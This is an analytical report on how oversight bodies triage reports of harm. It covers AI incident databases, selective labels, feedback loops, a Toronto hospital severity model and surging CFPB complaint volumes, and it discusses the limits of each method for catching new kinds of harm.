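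Language models make a classification scheme easier to revise than manual coding does, because they can re-sort all the old reports under the new scheme. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) gives this as one reason for building a tool that uses Claude Sonnet to classify the contents of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. In spot checks, about 20% of the tool's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points. Someone still has to think of a new category before the tool can sort reports into it.

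### Scores for harms listed in advance

Some triage models score each report separately for several harms that the developers choose beforehand. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific safety signal prioritization of antibody-drug conjugates in breast cancer*, built such models from FDA reports about three drugs that use an antibody to carry a cell-killing substance to the tumour. Each model covered one of 11 kinds of event, including lung inflammation, liver damage and nerve damage. They trained the models on 5,288 reports submitted up to the end of 2022, then tested them on 8,241 reports from 2023 to 2025.

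The AUC ranged from 0.593 for infusion and allergic reactions, not far above the 0.5 of random scoring, to 0.772 for lung inflammation. These results are modest partly because the models used only facts such as the drug, the patient's age, the region and the time to onset, not the narrative. Testing on later reports is also harder, and more realistic, than testing on a random share of reports from the same years.

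A higher AUC would not help the models detect a kind of event outside the 11 they score. If one of the drugs began to damage patients' hearing, a report of it would receive 11 scores, none of them about hearing. Perfect models would make this worse, because they would correctly give the report a low score on all 11. The team also left a fourth drug, datopotamab deruxtecan, out of the models because it had only 148 breast-cancer reports, yet one would most expect unknown harms from a recently launched drug.

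Tang and colleagues call the models exploratory, and they also ran statistical tests on all 1,794 reaction codes in the reports. Of these, 236 passed, and clinicians kept 138 of those as medically meaningful. This wider search could detect hearing loss, which has a code, once at least ten reports mentioned it, but it would still miss any reaction that has no code.

### New events filed as old ones

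Linking duplicate reports can hide a new event that resembles an old one. Two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car are separate events, but their descriptions may be almost identical.

In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the linking of new reports to existing incidents in the AI Incident Database. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports that editors had already matched by hand. Their best model ranks existing incidents by how similar their text is to the new report's. On 475 test reports, the correct incident was among the top three 98.2% of the time when the model had both title and description, and 77.2% when it had only the title. A standard keyword method reached 58.4%.

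These figures are impressive, but the task was narrow. Every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the test did not measure whether the method could recognize a new one. Because the method always returns a ranking, it would suggest three existing incidents even for the first report of an unprecedented failure. A minimum similarity score for a match might solve this, but Russo and colleagues did not test one. They offer the suggestions as help for editors, who could reject all three.

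The AI Incident Database's editors seem more worried about the opposite mistake, counting one event twice. The database's guide has them check that they haven't mistaken a later article, lawsuit or correction for a new event, and refers them to more detailed guidance when the same event may already have an entry.

How strictly a system merges reports can greatly change the number of incidents it finds. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports of AI-related harm into incidents. Early trials merged any reports connected by a chain of matches, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This put more than 260,000 reports into a single cluster. Requiring each report to match every other report in its cluster gave 54,386 incidents instead. On a test set with 351 real incidents, the stricter rule produced 476, so it split some events into several.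 Splitting is the safer mistake when looking for new harms, because a duplicate takes a reader a few extra minutes, while a wrongly merged report may never be read.

### Editors and language models in AI incident databases

Volunteers submit news articles, legal filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to accept. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so a harm that nobody writes about is unlikely to get in.

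The AI Incident Database is fairly open to new kinds of harm that do receive coverage. It accepts or rejects reports under what it calls "a growing rule set", and according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), editors have spent years revising their guidelines in response to new technologies and harms. It also has a separate class, "issues", for harms that might happen but haven't yet. Category labels are optional, and Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that most entries lack them. The missing labels make it harder to compile statistics, but making labels optional lets editors record a new kind of harm before a label for it exists.

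The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that depends far more on language models, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. A commercial news service groups articles into events and passes on those that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. GPT-4o mini, a small model, reads a summary of each event and discards events that seem unrelated to harm. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events, then does the same for the individual articles. A third model, o3-mini, compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file to determine whether to merge them. If it finds no match, the system creates a new entry, which Russo's method could not do.

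The monitor keeps 1% to 3% of the events, a range that comes from the two daily figures for incidents and hazards in the OECD's description, about 10 and 30. The description gives no error rate for the filter and mentions no human check of the rejected events. To be kept, a new kind of harm has to fit one of the four kinds in the OECD's definition: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. These are broad, but a small model judges each event from a short summary. An event that the news service hasn't tagged as being about AI never reaches the models.

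In mid-2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The gap comes partly from automated collection, which covers far more news, and partly from double counting. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage often becomes a separate entry. It also includes articles about general trends, although its definition requires specific events.

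Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For the United States in 2024 and 2025, they found 85 matching entries in the OECD monitor and 14 in the AI Incident Database. After they removed duplicates and general articles, four individual cases remained from the OECD monitor and eight from the AI Incident Database. The searches were not identical and the numbers are tiny, but the OECD monitor, though larger, was clearly not the more complete database for this harm.

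Both counts are also tiny compared with the likely scale of the problem. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 US users had about 12 million conversations in which they sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 4 million of them. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, so it could be far off, and a bad response doesn't always lead to injury. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, chatbots responded badly in about 40,000 conversations, so the problem is hardly rare.

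### Harms that people found by reading

In early 2021, as European countries gave millions of people AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, a few recipients developed blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. They also had very few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Doctors found the combination strange because a shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding.

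On 10 March the European Medicines Agency had 30 reports of clots of all kinds among nearly 5 million vaccinated people, no more than it would have expected without a vaccine. The count under this existing heading was reassuring. Five days later Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, recommended a pause because its experts had counted only clots in the brain's veins and found seven cases among 1.6 million vaccinated people, where they expected about one. In April the European agency listed clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect. Researchers traced the disorder, now called vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia, to antibodies against a protein that platelets release.

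Counting helped confirm this harm, but only after clinicians had looked closely at individual patients and chosen a narrower group to count. The harm was both rare and new, and AI triage was not involved. A model that gave weight to death and hospital treatment would probably have ranked the worst cases high, but its scores would not have shown that the cases were related, because each score describes a single report.

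In October 2025 the magazine *WIRED* reported on about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that people had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. Most were routine, such as trouble cancelling a subscription, but in at least seven, people said that the chatbot had brought on or fed delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis. The FTC receives millions of consumer reports a year and sorts them under headings such as impostor scams, identity theft and online shopping. Delusions fit none of these headings, so a worried mother's complaint about them could easily end up in the same category as a complaint about a refund.

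The seven complaints justified a closer look, though they do not prove that the chatbot caused the delusions, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. The journalists found the complaints by searching for the product's name and reading the results. An oversight body can do the same for any product that has recently reached many people. The search takes little effort and needs no AI, but it only works if someone already suspects the product.

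### Ways to catch a new kind of harm

The simplest remedy is to let a report go unclassified and have a person read the "other" pile. In the example of the bank assistant, that pile would hold 306 complaints. At five minutes each, one person could read them in about 26 hours and would find six very similar stories. Zhang and colleagues advise users of their data that incidents under "other" may point to emerging risks, but they do not report having found any that way. Lambros and Wilson's results suggest that a pile filled by a language model would miss about half of the reports that belong there and might contain many that don't. Reading it is still worth the time, in part because the six complaints would lead a curious reader to search for the other 54.

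Clustering groups reports by the similarity of their text, without a list of categories, so it could bring together the 60 bank complaints filed under four headings. The OECD has applied it to the monitor's data. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks their coverage over time, which is useful for seeing how public attention shifts. But with thousands of reports in 14 groups, a new harm with 60 reports would not stand out. Smaller clusters would reveal it, but staff would have many more to inspect, and the RiskNet trials show how sensitive the result is to the merging rule.

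Outlier detection measures the distance between each new report and its nearest neighbours among the old ones, then flags the most distant. An unusual text does not always describe an unusual harm, so the flagged reports would include spam, rambling letters and complaints in a language that few people use. The method can also stop working as complaints accumulate. By the second month, the first 60 complaints about the assistant are on file, so the next 60 no longer look unusual. Comparing new reports only with those from before a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year, avoids this. Russo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both calculate the similarity scores that such a system would need, but neither team tested the scores for finding new harms.

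The most promising approach is probably to have a language model read each report before it sees any categories. The model would write one sentence on what went wrong and who suffered, and software would group similar sentences. Staff would then look at groups that match no existing category. For the bank complaints, sentences like "the assistant said it had cancelled a payment, but the payment went through" would appear 60 times, whatever category each complaint was filed under.

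The evidence for this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues' language model recognised 97% of the articles about AI risk in a random sample of 2,000, and 95.5% of the articles it selected were about AI risk, so models can identify harm in general terms. But the project sets aside any article that doesn't identify an actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place, and in a test it kept only 76% of the articles that did describe a concrete event. Early accounts of a new harm are often vague on these points. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for specific harms, and its judgements fell within the range of human ones. But they tested only two questions, and they say their framework will not identify new mechanisms of harm, because an analyst has to define the harm before the search begins.

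The language models in these studies date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well recognise more of the reports that fit no category. An oversight body could test this by giving a current model the vaccine reports from February 2021, without the later diagnosis, and checking whether it groups the clots with the low platelet counts. The test needs a model that did not learn about the disorder in training, which rules out nearly every model now on sale.

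## Learning from past decisions: unexamined reports and feedback loops

Most triage models learn from an oversight body's past decisions, and those decisions also determined which reports the body learned the truth about. A harm that staff rarely looked into can therefore rank low year after year, even if it is common and has its own category.

### Selective labels

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict, such as "severe" or "not severe". Labels are selective when the body learns whether a report deserves attention only if someone chose to examine it. Let X be the information the model has about a report, let Y be 1 if the report deserves attention and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be 1 if someone examined it. The body wants to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that a report deserves attention given that information, but its records contain Y only for reports with S = 1.

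*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem, using bail as an example. Judges learn whether defendants return to court only if they release them, so nobody can check a program's predictions about the people kept in jail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) recounts that medical statisticians had studied a closely related problem, which they called verification bias, since at least the late 1970s. It distorts estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy when doctors verify the diagnosis for only some patients.

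Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge released 90% of defendants, so the court knows how nearly all of them behaved. The program marks the riskiest of those released for detention until only 70% of all defendants would have gone free. Researchers can then compare its failure rate with that of a stricter judge who released 70%, provided that the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. The method needs at least one decision-maker who says yes to most cases, but in triage even a generous assessor may pursue only a few reports in a hundred.

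An oversight body has one advantage over a court, because an unread report from 2019 is still on file and someone could read it today.

An oversight body has labels only for the reports its staff examined, and staff chose the ones that looked serious to them at the time. A model trained on those labels therefore learns their judgement, including any blind spots, along with the facts. The test data come from the same records, so the model's test score cannot show those blind spots.

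An oversight body nearly always learns how important a report was only by examining it, though a court ruling or a death register sometimes reveals the importance of a report that nobody examined. Staff judgement determines which reports are examined, unless staff also open some at random. Participants in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health staff in Australia and other countries, said that hospital staff use a harm score to decide how deeply to review an incident. Line managers, who may have a conflict of interest, verify the score, and committees commonly lower the scores of incidents first rated severe. The participants also said that reporters often misunderstand the criteria and rate incidents too high, so many of the reductions may be correct.

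The conclusion about the test score is firmer than the one about the model. A model trained on a thousand severe reports may flag another that staff overlooked, but the test would count that as a mistake.

### Two ways to train, and how each goes wrong

Developers can train on the examined reports alone, or on all reports with the unexamined ones labelled unimportant. A hypothetical hospital illustrates the difference. Its screeners pass suspicious reports to a committee, which decides whether they are severe. The screeners escalate nearly every report with alarming wording, but they escalate a blandly worded one only if something outside the text worries them, such as a phone call from the ward. They have always considered reports about late doses of medicine unimportant, although one in 20 describes severe harm.

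| Kind of report | Received (truly severe) | Escalated (truly severe) | True share severe | Share severe, escalated reports only | Share severe, if the rest count as not severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | 1,000 (200) | 950 (190) | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Late doses | 1,000 (50) | 10 (5) | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Bland wording | 10,000 (100) | 278 (80) | 1% | 29% | 0.8% |

A model trained only on the escalated reports would rank those with alarming wording last, although they are the most dangerous kind. Screeners escalated bland reports only when they had another reason to worry, such as a phone call, so the few that reached the committee were often severe. Because the model has no data on the phone call, it treats bland wording itself as a sign of danger.

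Counting the reports that screeners did not escalate as not severe gives a much better order, but reports of late doses, 5% of which are truly severe, now rank below bland reports, 1% of which are. The model then estimates P(S = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the probability that screeners would escalate such a report multiplied by the probability that an escalated one proves severe. If screeners almost never escalate a kind of report, the product is close to zero however dangerous the incidents are.

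The 45 severe late-dose reports that nobody escalated are also labeled "not severe" in the test data. A model that ranked them high would be scored as raising 45 false alarms, and a model that ranked them low would look more precise. D’Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this is a general difficulty, because the evaluation data come from the decision system that the developers want to improve.

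Schubert and colleagues found a reversal like the one in the table in real medical data. They trained three models to predict, from a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), who would need a stent or bypass. The training data came from visits to a hospital emergency department after which doctors had examined the patient's heart arteries with a catheter. Among such patients, the models had an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then tested whether the models could predict major cardiovascular events within 30 days of 65,854 visits followed by neither a catheter examination nor a stress test. The AUC was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance.

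Schubert and colleagues think that doctors sent patients with a normal-looking ECG for a catheter examination mostly when something else, such as a blood test, alarmed them. The models learned to associate a normal ECG with disease, which was wrong for untested patients. Part of the drop may come from the two AUCs measuring different outcomes, but an unsuitable outcome would push the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. Models trained on patients in Chongqing to recognise three particular types of heart attack kept an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 in the untested group. A model for unstable angina, which can leave no trace on an ECG, scored 0.310.

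In the team's simulations, the reversal appeared only when testing was selective and many cases were undetectable from the model's input. Weighting the tested patients to correct for selection prevented it only if the weights included information that the doctors had and the model lacked. An oversight body would have some of the equivalent information if its staff noted why they escalated each report.

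### The Toronto hospital study

Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, trained a triage model on 101,239 incident reports that staff in a large Canadian hospital system filed between January 2017 and March 2025. Patient safety specialists had screened the reports and passed 2,675 of them (2.6%) to a committee of clinicians, managers and other experts. The committee judged 1,037 to be severe, 830 to be low severity and 56 to be near misses, and found no safety concern in the other 752. The 98,564 reports that the specialists did not pass on never reached the committee. Chen and colleagues assumed that none of these was severe and put them in the "no safety concern" group.

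The best model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. It read only the free-text description of each incident. The researchers trained it to rank reports by severity, using comparisons between reports instead of assigning each one to a category. They held back 20% of the reports as a test set, or about 20,250 reports with some 207 known severe events.

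The model placed 77% of the known severe events in its top 200 (95% confidence interval 72% to 82%). Ranking the same reports by the reporters' own severity ratings placed only 21% there, and the same language model trained to assign categories placed 63% there. These results are strong because 200 reports are only 1% of the test set, or about ten a month at the rate the hospitals receive them.

The reporters' ratings are a weak baseline, however. In a separate test on committee-reviewed reports alone, the model's top 200 included 83% of the severe events, and the top 200 by reporters' ratings included 41%. Picking 200 at random from the test's roughly 535 reports would have captured about 37%.

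The study could not compare the model with the screening specialists it is meant to help. Every severe event in the data is one that a specialist escalated, so the specialists' recall is 100% by construction.

### How many severe reports might be among the 98,564

If 0.5% of the unreviewed reports were severe, there would be 493 of them, bringing the true total to 1,530. The old process would then have found only about 68% of severe events. The table shows the results for other rates and what each would mean for the model's 77%.

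| Severe share of the unreviewed reports | Severe reports missed | Share of severe reports the old process found | Model's recall in its top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the study's assumption) | 0 | 100% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 91% | 70% to 79% |
| 0.5% | 493 | 68% | 52% to 65% |
| 1% | 986 | 51% | 39% to 49% |

The last column is a range because nobody knows how the model ranked the missed reports. The low end assumes that none of them made the top 200, and the high end assumes that they filled as many as possible of the roughly 40 places not taken by known severe events. Both ends also assume that the missed reports are spread evenly, so that a fifth of them fall in the test set. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives such ranges formally for the average of the worst outcomes, and calculates which extra labels would narrow the range most for their cost.

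The 0.5% is an assumption, and the closest evidence comes from another country and a narrower set of reports. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, Hope, Bowers and colleagues (2026) searched for incidents with injectable medicines for dying patients and drew a random sample of 1,000 reports that staff in England and Wales had filed as "no harm". Of these, 388 met the study's criteria. The researchers read the narratives and found that 107 of the 388 (28%) described harm, which was low in 94 cases, moderate in 12 and fatal in one. In the fatal case, a nurse gave a patient 15 mg of an antipsychotic instead of the prescribed 1.5 mg and realised the mistake about four hours later.

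Part of the 28% comes from counting psychological harm, which 43 of the reports described and the official definitions did not explicitly include at the time. The single death is the figure closest to the Toronto question, since the researchers rated no other report as severe. One in 388 is about 0.26%, but with only one case the true rate could be anywhere from less than 0.01% to 1.4%. Reporters had rated these reports themselves but no specialist had screened them, which should make the rate of hidden severe cases higher than in Toronto. On the other hand, nurses reporting on dying patients may be less likely than others to record a death as harm.

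Only 886 of the 101,239 Toronto reports are labelled as low-severity events or near misses, fewer than the 1,037 labelled severe. Minor incidents far outnumber severe ones in hospitals, as Hope and colleagues note, so most of the minor ones must be wrongly labelled "no safety concern". The label therefore means only that a specialist didn't escalate the report, though this doesn't show that severe events were mislabelled too.

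Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the assumption reflects how the hospitals operate, and that they are not claiming the unreviewed reports were free of safety concerns. They needed it to test the model on a realistic stream of reports, about 1% of which are known to be severe, because 39% of the committee-reviewed reports are severe. They also trained the model on the committee's final ratings rather than on early decisions to escalate, which may not match the severity the committee later settles on.

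That last point only partly answers the objection, because the model learns from the committee only on the reports the committee saw. The label "no safety concern" on the other 97% comes from the screeners. The committee-reviewed set avoids these doubtful labels, and Chen and colleagues call it the more direct test. But it contains only reports that a specialist already thought might be severe, so it can't show how the model ranks the kinds of reports that specialists pass over.

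The researchers also tested the model on later reports. They trained it on the earliest 70%, tuned it on the next 10%, and used it to rank the most recent 20%. It placed 81% of severe events in the top 200, about as many as before. Because the researchers had no patient identifiers, a random split could have put one report of an event in the training data and another in the test data, allowing the model to recognise the second from the first. Splitting by date makes that much less likely. But the later reports were labelled by the same two-stage process, so the test shows only that the model kept matching that process's labels, and the process may itself have missed severe events.

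*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a more careful version of the Toronto assumption. Where experts would almost all make the same decision about a case, a developer can treat that decision as the label. To use this method in Toronto, developers would need to know how often two specialists agree not to escalate the same report. The method would still fail for the late doses in the invented hospital, where the screeners agree with one another but are wrong.

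Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the full-data result may partly measure the model's ability to reproduce past triage, and they suggest that specialists independently review a sample of the unescalated reports. (The section on audits of low-ranked reports covers how to draw such a sample.) As a smaller check, specialists could spend a day or two reading the roughly 40 reports in the model's top 200 that have no "severe" label. If several turned out to be severe, the model would have found severe reports that past triage missed.

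### Feedback loops

A model trained on old decisions copies their blind spots. If the oversight body then retrains it on decisions the model has shaped, those blind spots can grow. In this feedback loop, each round of triage determines the data used to train or steer the next.

In the invented hospital, the model scores reports of late doses below the cut-off. Screeners used to open a few of them and escalate ten a year. Now nobody reads any, so none is labelled "severe" that year. When the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the apparent share of severe cases among late-dose reports has fallen from 0.5% to zero, so the model scores them even lower. In the annual statistics, it looks as if the hospital has solved the problem of late doses.

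*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved how far such a loop can go. It studies police patrols, so it is only indirect evidence about complaint triage. In its model, a police department has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crime on record in each. Every morning the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. The urn therefore represents what the department believes about crime and also determines where it looks.

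If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the number of balls of each colour at the start, so the department never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%, though B has only about 52% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of actual drug use. Patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the area with more drug use, but in the urn simulation all of them went there.

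Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because residents can call the police regardless of where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues show that these calls do not remove the error entirely, but their formula implies that it can become small. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the 10% neighbourhood ends up with 46.4% of patrols when it should have 47.6%. The formula gives the busier of the two Oakland areas about 60% of patrols.

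Reports of harm arrive whether or not anyone reads them, much like residents' calls to the police. Labels exist only for reports that someone has reviewed, so they are more like the crimes that patrols discover. A method that counts every coded report, such as disproportionality analysis, therefore has some protection against the feedback loop, while a model trained only on what reviewers confirmed has very little.

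Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the department sends the officer to A 90% of the time, it should discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and 10% of those found in B. The urn then converges on the true ratio. A similar correction keeps every finding but gives it less weight the more often the officer visits that neighbourhood. Both corrections work only if every neighbourhood has some chance of a visit. In triage with a fixed cut-off, low-ranked reports are never read, and weighting can't make up for findings that don't exist. The correction therefore works only if staff also read some low-ranked reports at random.

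*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the feedback loop can occur even if nothing in the outside world changes. The body publishes a model, uses it to score incoming cases, learns the outcomes only of cases above a threshold, and retrains the model on those. In the paper's proof, every case deserves a yes, but 90% are of a kind that the model scores below the threshold. Retraining on only the other 10% pushes the model to the setting that most favours their kind, at the opposite end of the permitted range from the correct setting.

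One remedy is to assume only that the probability of each missing label lies within a known range, and to train the model against the worst case in that range. In a simulation of lending, a model trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained with every label. But someone must know a useful range, which for low-ranked reports means having read some of them.

The urn model probably overstates the danger of feedback loops in modern triage because it tracks only counts, so nothing learned about one category can inform another. A language model that has learned from falls and surgical errors how severe harm is described may apply that to late doses as well. None of these studies observed a loop in a working oversight body. Still, a model's inputs can be part of a loop along with its labels. Lareb's text-length feature, for example, reflected how interested staff already were in a report.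 Gaming can make a loop worse when supervised firms write the labels themselves.

### Reporters who stop reporting

The people who send in reports can also create a feedback loop, because they may stop reporting if nothing happens. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates this for a body that receives reports about AI systems such as chatbots. Reports come from the public (25 a month on average), from organised crowdsourcing events (12) and from experts (5). The simulation uses the first three months to set the body's capacity at half of what it would need to handle every report. It runs each supervision policy 100 times, and each run covers 15 months.

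Each report has a damage value and an accessibility value between 0 and 1, which stands for how easily people could run into the problem. The priority score is

p = log(1 + accessibility × damage).

The logarithm stops a few extreme reports from dominating. With natural logarithms, a public report with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100 scores 4.3, and an expert report with accessibility 0.3 and damage 500 scores 5.0. The four policies are to handle reports in order of arrival, pick them at random, pick the set with the highest total priority, and pick by priority while covering different types of risk.

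| Policy | Mean damage per report handled | Mean staff effort per report | Damage per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181.48 | 8.60 | 21 |
| Random | 205.43 | 8.17 | 25 |
| Priority-based | 558.78 | 11.18 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 457.86 | 9.67 | 47 |

Priority-based handling addressed about three times as much damage per report as first come, first served. The reports it selected also took more work, so it addressed about 2.4 times as much damage per unit of staff effort (the last column divides the published averages). The policy that also aims for diversity did almost as well by this measure.

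Much of the result follows from the assumptions, which ensured that expert reports would do well in any ranking by damage. Cebrian and colleagues drew damage from a skewed (Pareto) distribution, with a scale of 100 for public reports, 200 for crowdsourced ones and 500 for expert ones, and made extreme values most likely for experts. With the parameters they give, the average damage for expert reports is ten times that for public ones. The average for random picks, 205, suggests that the code used a variant of the distribution in which the ratio is 20.

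The simulated body also knows how much damage each report involves before anyone has examined it, so its ranking contains no errors. A real body has only the guesses of a model trained on selective labels, so its gain would be smaller by an amount the simulation can't estimate.

The feedback loop comes from a separate calculation. Each month, a source's incentive to report rises if the body handled more than an expected share of that source's reports and falls if it handled less, staying between 0.5 and 1.5 times its starting level. Under policies that favour high-priority reports, the experts' incentive rose while the public's and the crowdsourcers' fell. Security problems became less common, and problems with content moderation and everyday use came back. The simulation's design partly accounts for this outcome too, because only the public reports problems with content moderation and everyday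 use.

Cebrian and colleagues then applied their priority formula to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic in a dataset. The formula again put the high-damage cases first, as it was designed to do. This doesn't test the feedback loop, because the conversations include no reporters who could become discouraged. The simulation does show that a sensible priority rule can unintentionally silence a source, if reporters respond to neglect as the team assumed.

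Hospital staff say that a lack of feedback discourages them from reporting incidents. Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies of the English health service in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* and found that lack of feedback was among the main barriers to reporting, along with lack of time and a culture of blame. In one of the studies, a survey of 267 staff at five hospitals, only 28% of those who had filed a report said they got any feedback. In interviews for *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, on South African public hospitals, a doctor said there was "not much motivation" to fill in the forms because nobody knew what became of them.

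None of this evidence involves AI triage, and it covers people's stated motives, not whether they filed fewer reports. Hospital staff also have a professional duty to report, unlike bank customers with complaints, so members of the public may give up sooner. If they do, counting reports would protect less against the feedback loop, because fewer reports of a neglected harm would reach the body each month and its staff could easily mistake the falling numbers for an improvement.

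## Whose reports rise: volume, wording and source

A rise in reports can mislead an oversight body as easily as a fall, because some people send many more reports than others and write them more persuasively. A triage model can favour those people even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose a bank mistakenly charges two customers a $40 fee twice. One hires a lawyer, whose letter sets out the dates and cites the law the bank has broken. The other writes "they took $40 off me twice and no one picks up the phone". If staff have tended to pursue complaints that were easy to follow, a model trained on their decisions will probably rank the lawyer's letter higher. If the lawyer then sends the same letter for 500 other clients, the model may also treat their problem as widespread and the second customer's as a one-off.

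Some of this advantage is deserved. Staff can act faster on a complaint with dates in it, and 500 letters may describe 500 real victims. But neither the length of a letter nor the number of copies measures how much harm the bank did.

### One ranking for 6.6 million complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees banks, lenders and other financial firms in the United States, received 3,187,900 complaints in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reporting, in which credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep records of people's debts and payments for lenders, landlords and employers to consult. There were far fewer complaints about some other products, such as payday loans, title loans (secured on the borrower's car) and deposit advances (small advances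 on future income).

The table shows how many complaints the Bureau's staff would read in five of the 14 categories if they could read 20,000 a year. It assumes that a model ranks all complaints together, with the same spread of scores in every category. The last column also assumes that credit-reporting complaints had stayed at their 2019 level of about 155,000.

| Category | Complaints in 2025 | Read at 2025 volumes | Read if credit reporting had not grown |
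|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | 5,806,844 | 17,503 | 3,146 |
| Mortgages | 30,416 | 92 | 619 |
| Payday loans | 3,513 | 11 | 71 |
| Title loans | 1,125 | 3 | 23 |
| Deposit advances | 899 | 3 | 18 |

The payday-loan complaints are the same in both columns, but the growth in credit-reporting complaints has raised the score a complaint needs to reach staff. Staff would read 11 payday-loan complaints instead of 71, and might well miss a pattern they would have seen in the 71.

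The Bureau forwards most complaints to the companies involved, 97% of them within a day, so a shared ranking would not necessarily stop a borrower from getting an answer. But it would matter when the Bureau uses complaints to spot risks and decide where to act.

The spread of a real model's scores would differ between categories, depending on what developers trained it to predict. In 2025 companies reported giving relief in 40% of credit-reporting complaints and about 4% of payday-loan complaints. The relief for credit reporting was nearly always non-monetary, such as correcting a record. A model trained to predict relief of any kind would tend to put credit reporting near the top. One trained to predict monetary relief would put it near the bottom, because only 0.02% of credit-reporting complaints led to a payment, compared with 12% for credit cards. The second model would rank someone who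 lost a flat because of a stranger's debt on their record below someone seeking a refund of a card fee.

Guaranteeing each category a number of places would limit the crowding out. Reserving 200 places for each of the 14 categories would use 2,800 of the 20,000, and staff would read 200 payday-loan complaints however many arrived about credit reporting. In the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a similar policy did almost as well as ranking by priority alone. Staff could also compare each category with its own past volume. Title-loan complaints in 2025 were 39% above the monthly average of the previous two years, a rise too small to notice in the overall total.

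### Why the complaints doubled

The Bureau mostly blames misuse for the rise. Credit-repair firms charge people to get negative entries removed from their records, and some use the complaint form to do it. Social media influencers encourage followers to complain. The Bureau adds in its annual report that language models and AI agents help bad actors "flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". But it also lists more ordinary causes, including more users, more returning users and more complaints per session. Someone with one wrong entry can complain about the lender and all three big credit bureaus in a single session, which counts as four complaints.

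Neither the annual report's account of the surge nor a June 2026 CFPB statement on the complaint system estimates how many complaints came from bots or credit-repair firms. Companies told the Bureau they suspected fraud in about 469,800 complaints and an unauthorised third party in 63,200, together 9% of the complaints they received. One credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud reports, so the total may reflect that company's policy more than the amount of fraud.

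Consumer groups point to the number of people who got help. The three big credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. That suggests many real errors, but some of the relief may have gone to complaints about accurate entries. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* explains that credit-repair firms often challenge every negative entry automatically, hoping to overwhelm the investigators and get accurate entries deleted too.

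The cause matters for triage because a model could learn to treat the wording of mass-produced complaints as a sign of junk. Many debt-collection complaints, for example, demand the original "wet ink" contract, a phrase that sounds like it came from a template. If staff set most of these aside, the model would also rank down a complaint from a real identity theft victim who copied the phrase from a website.

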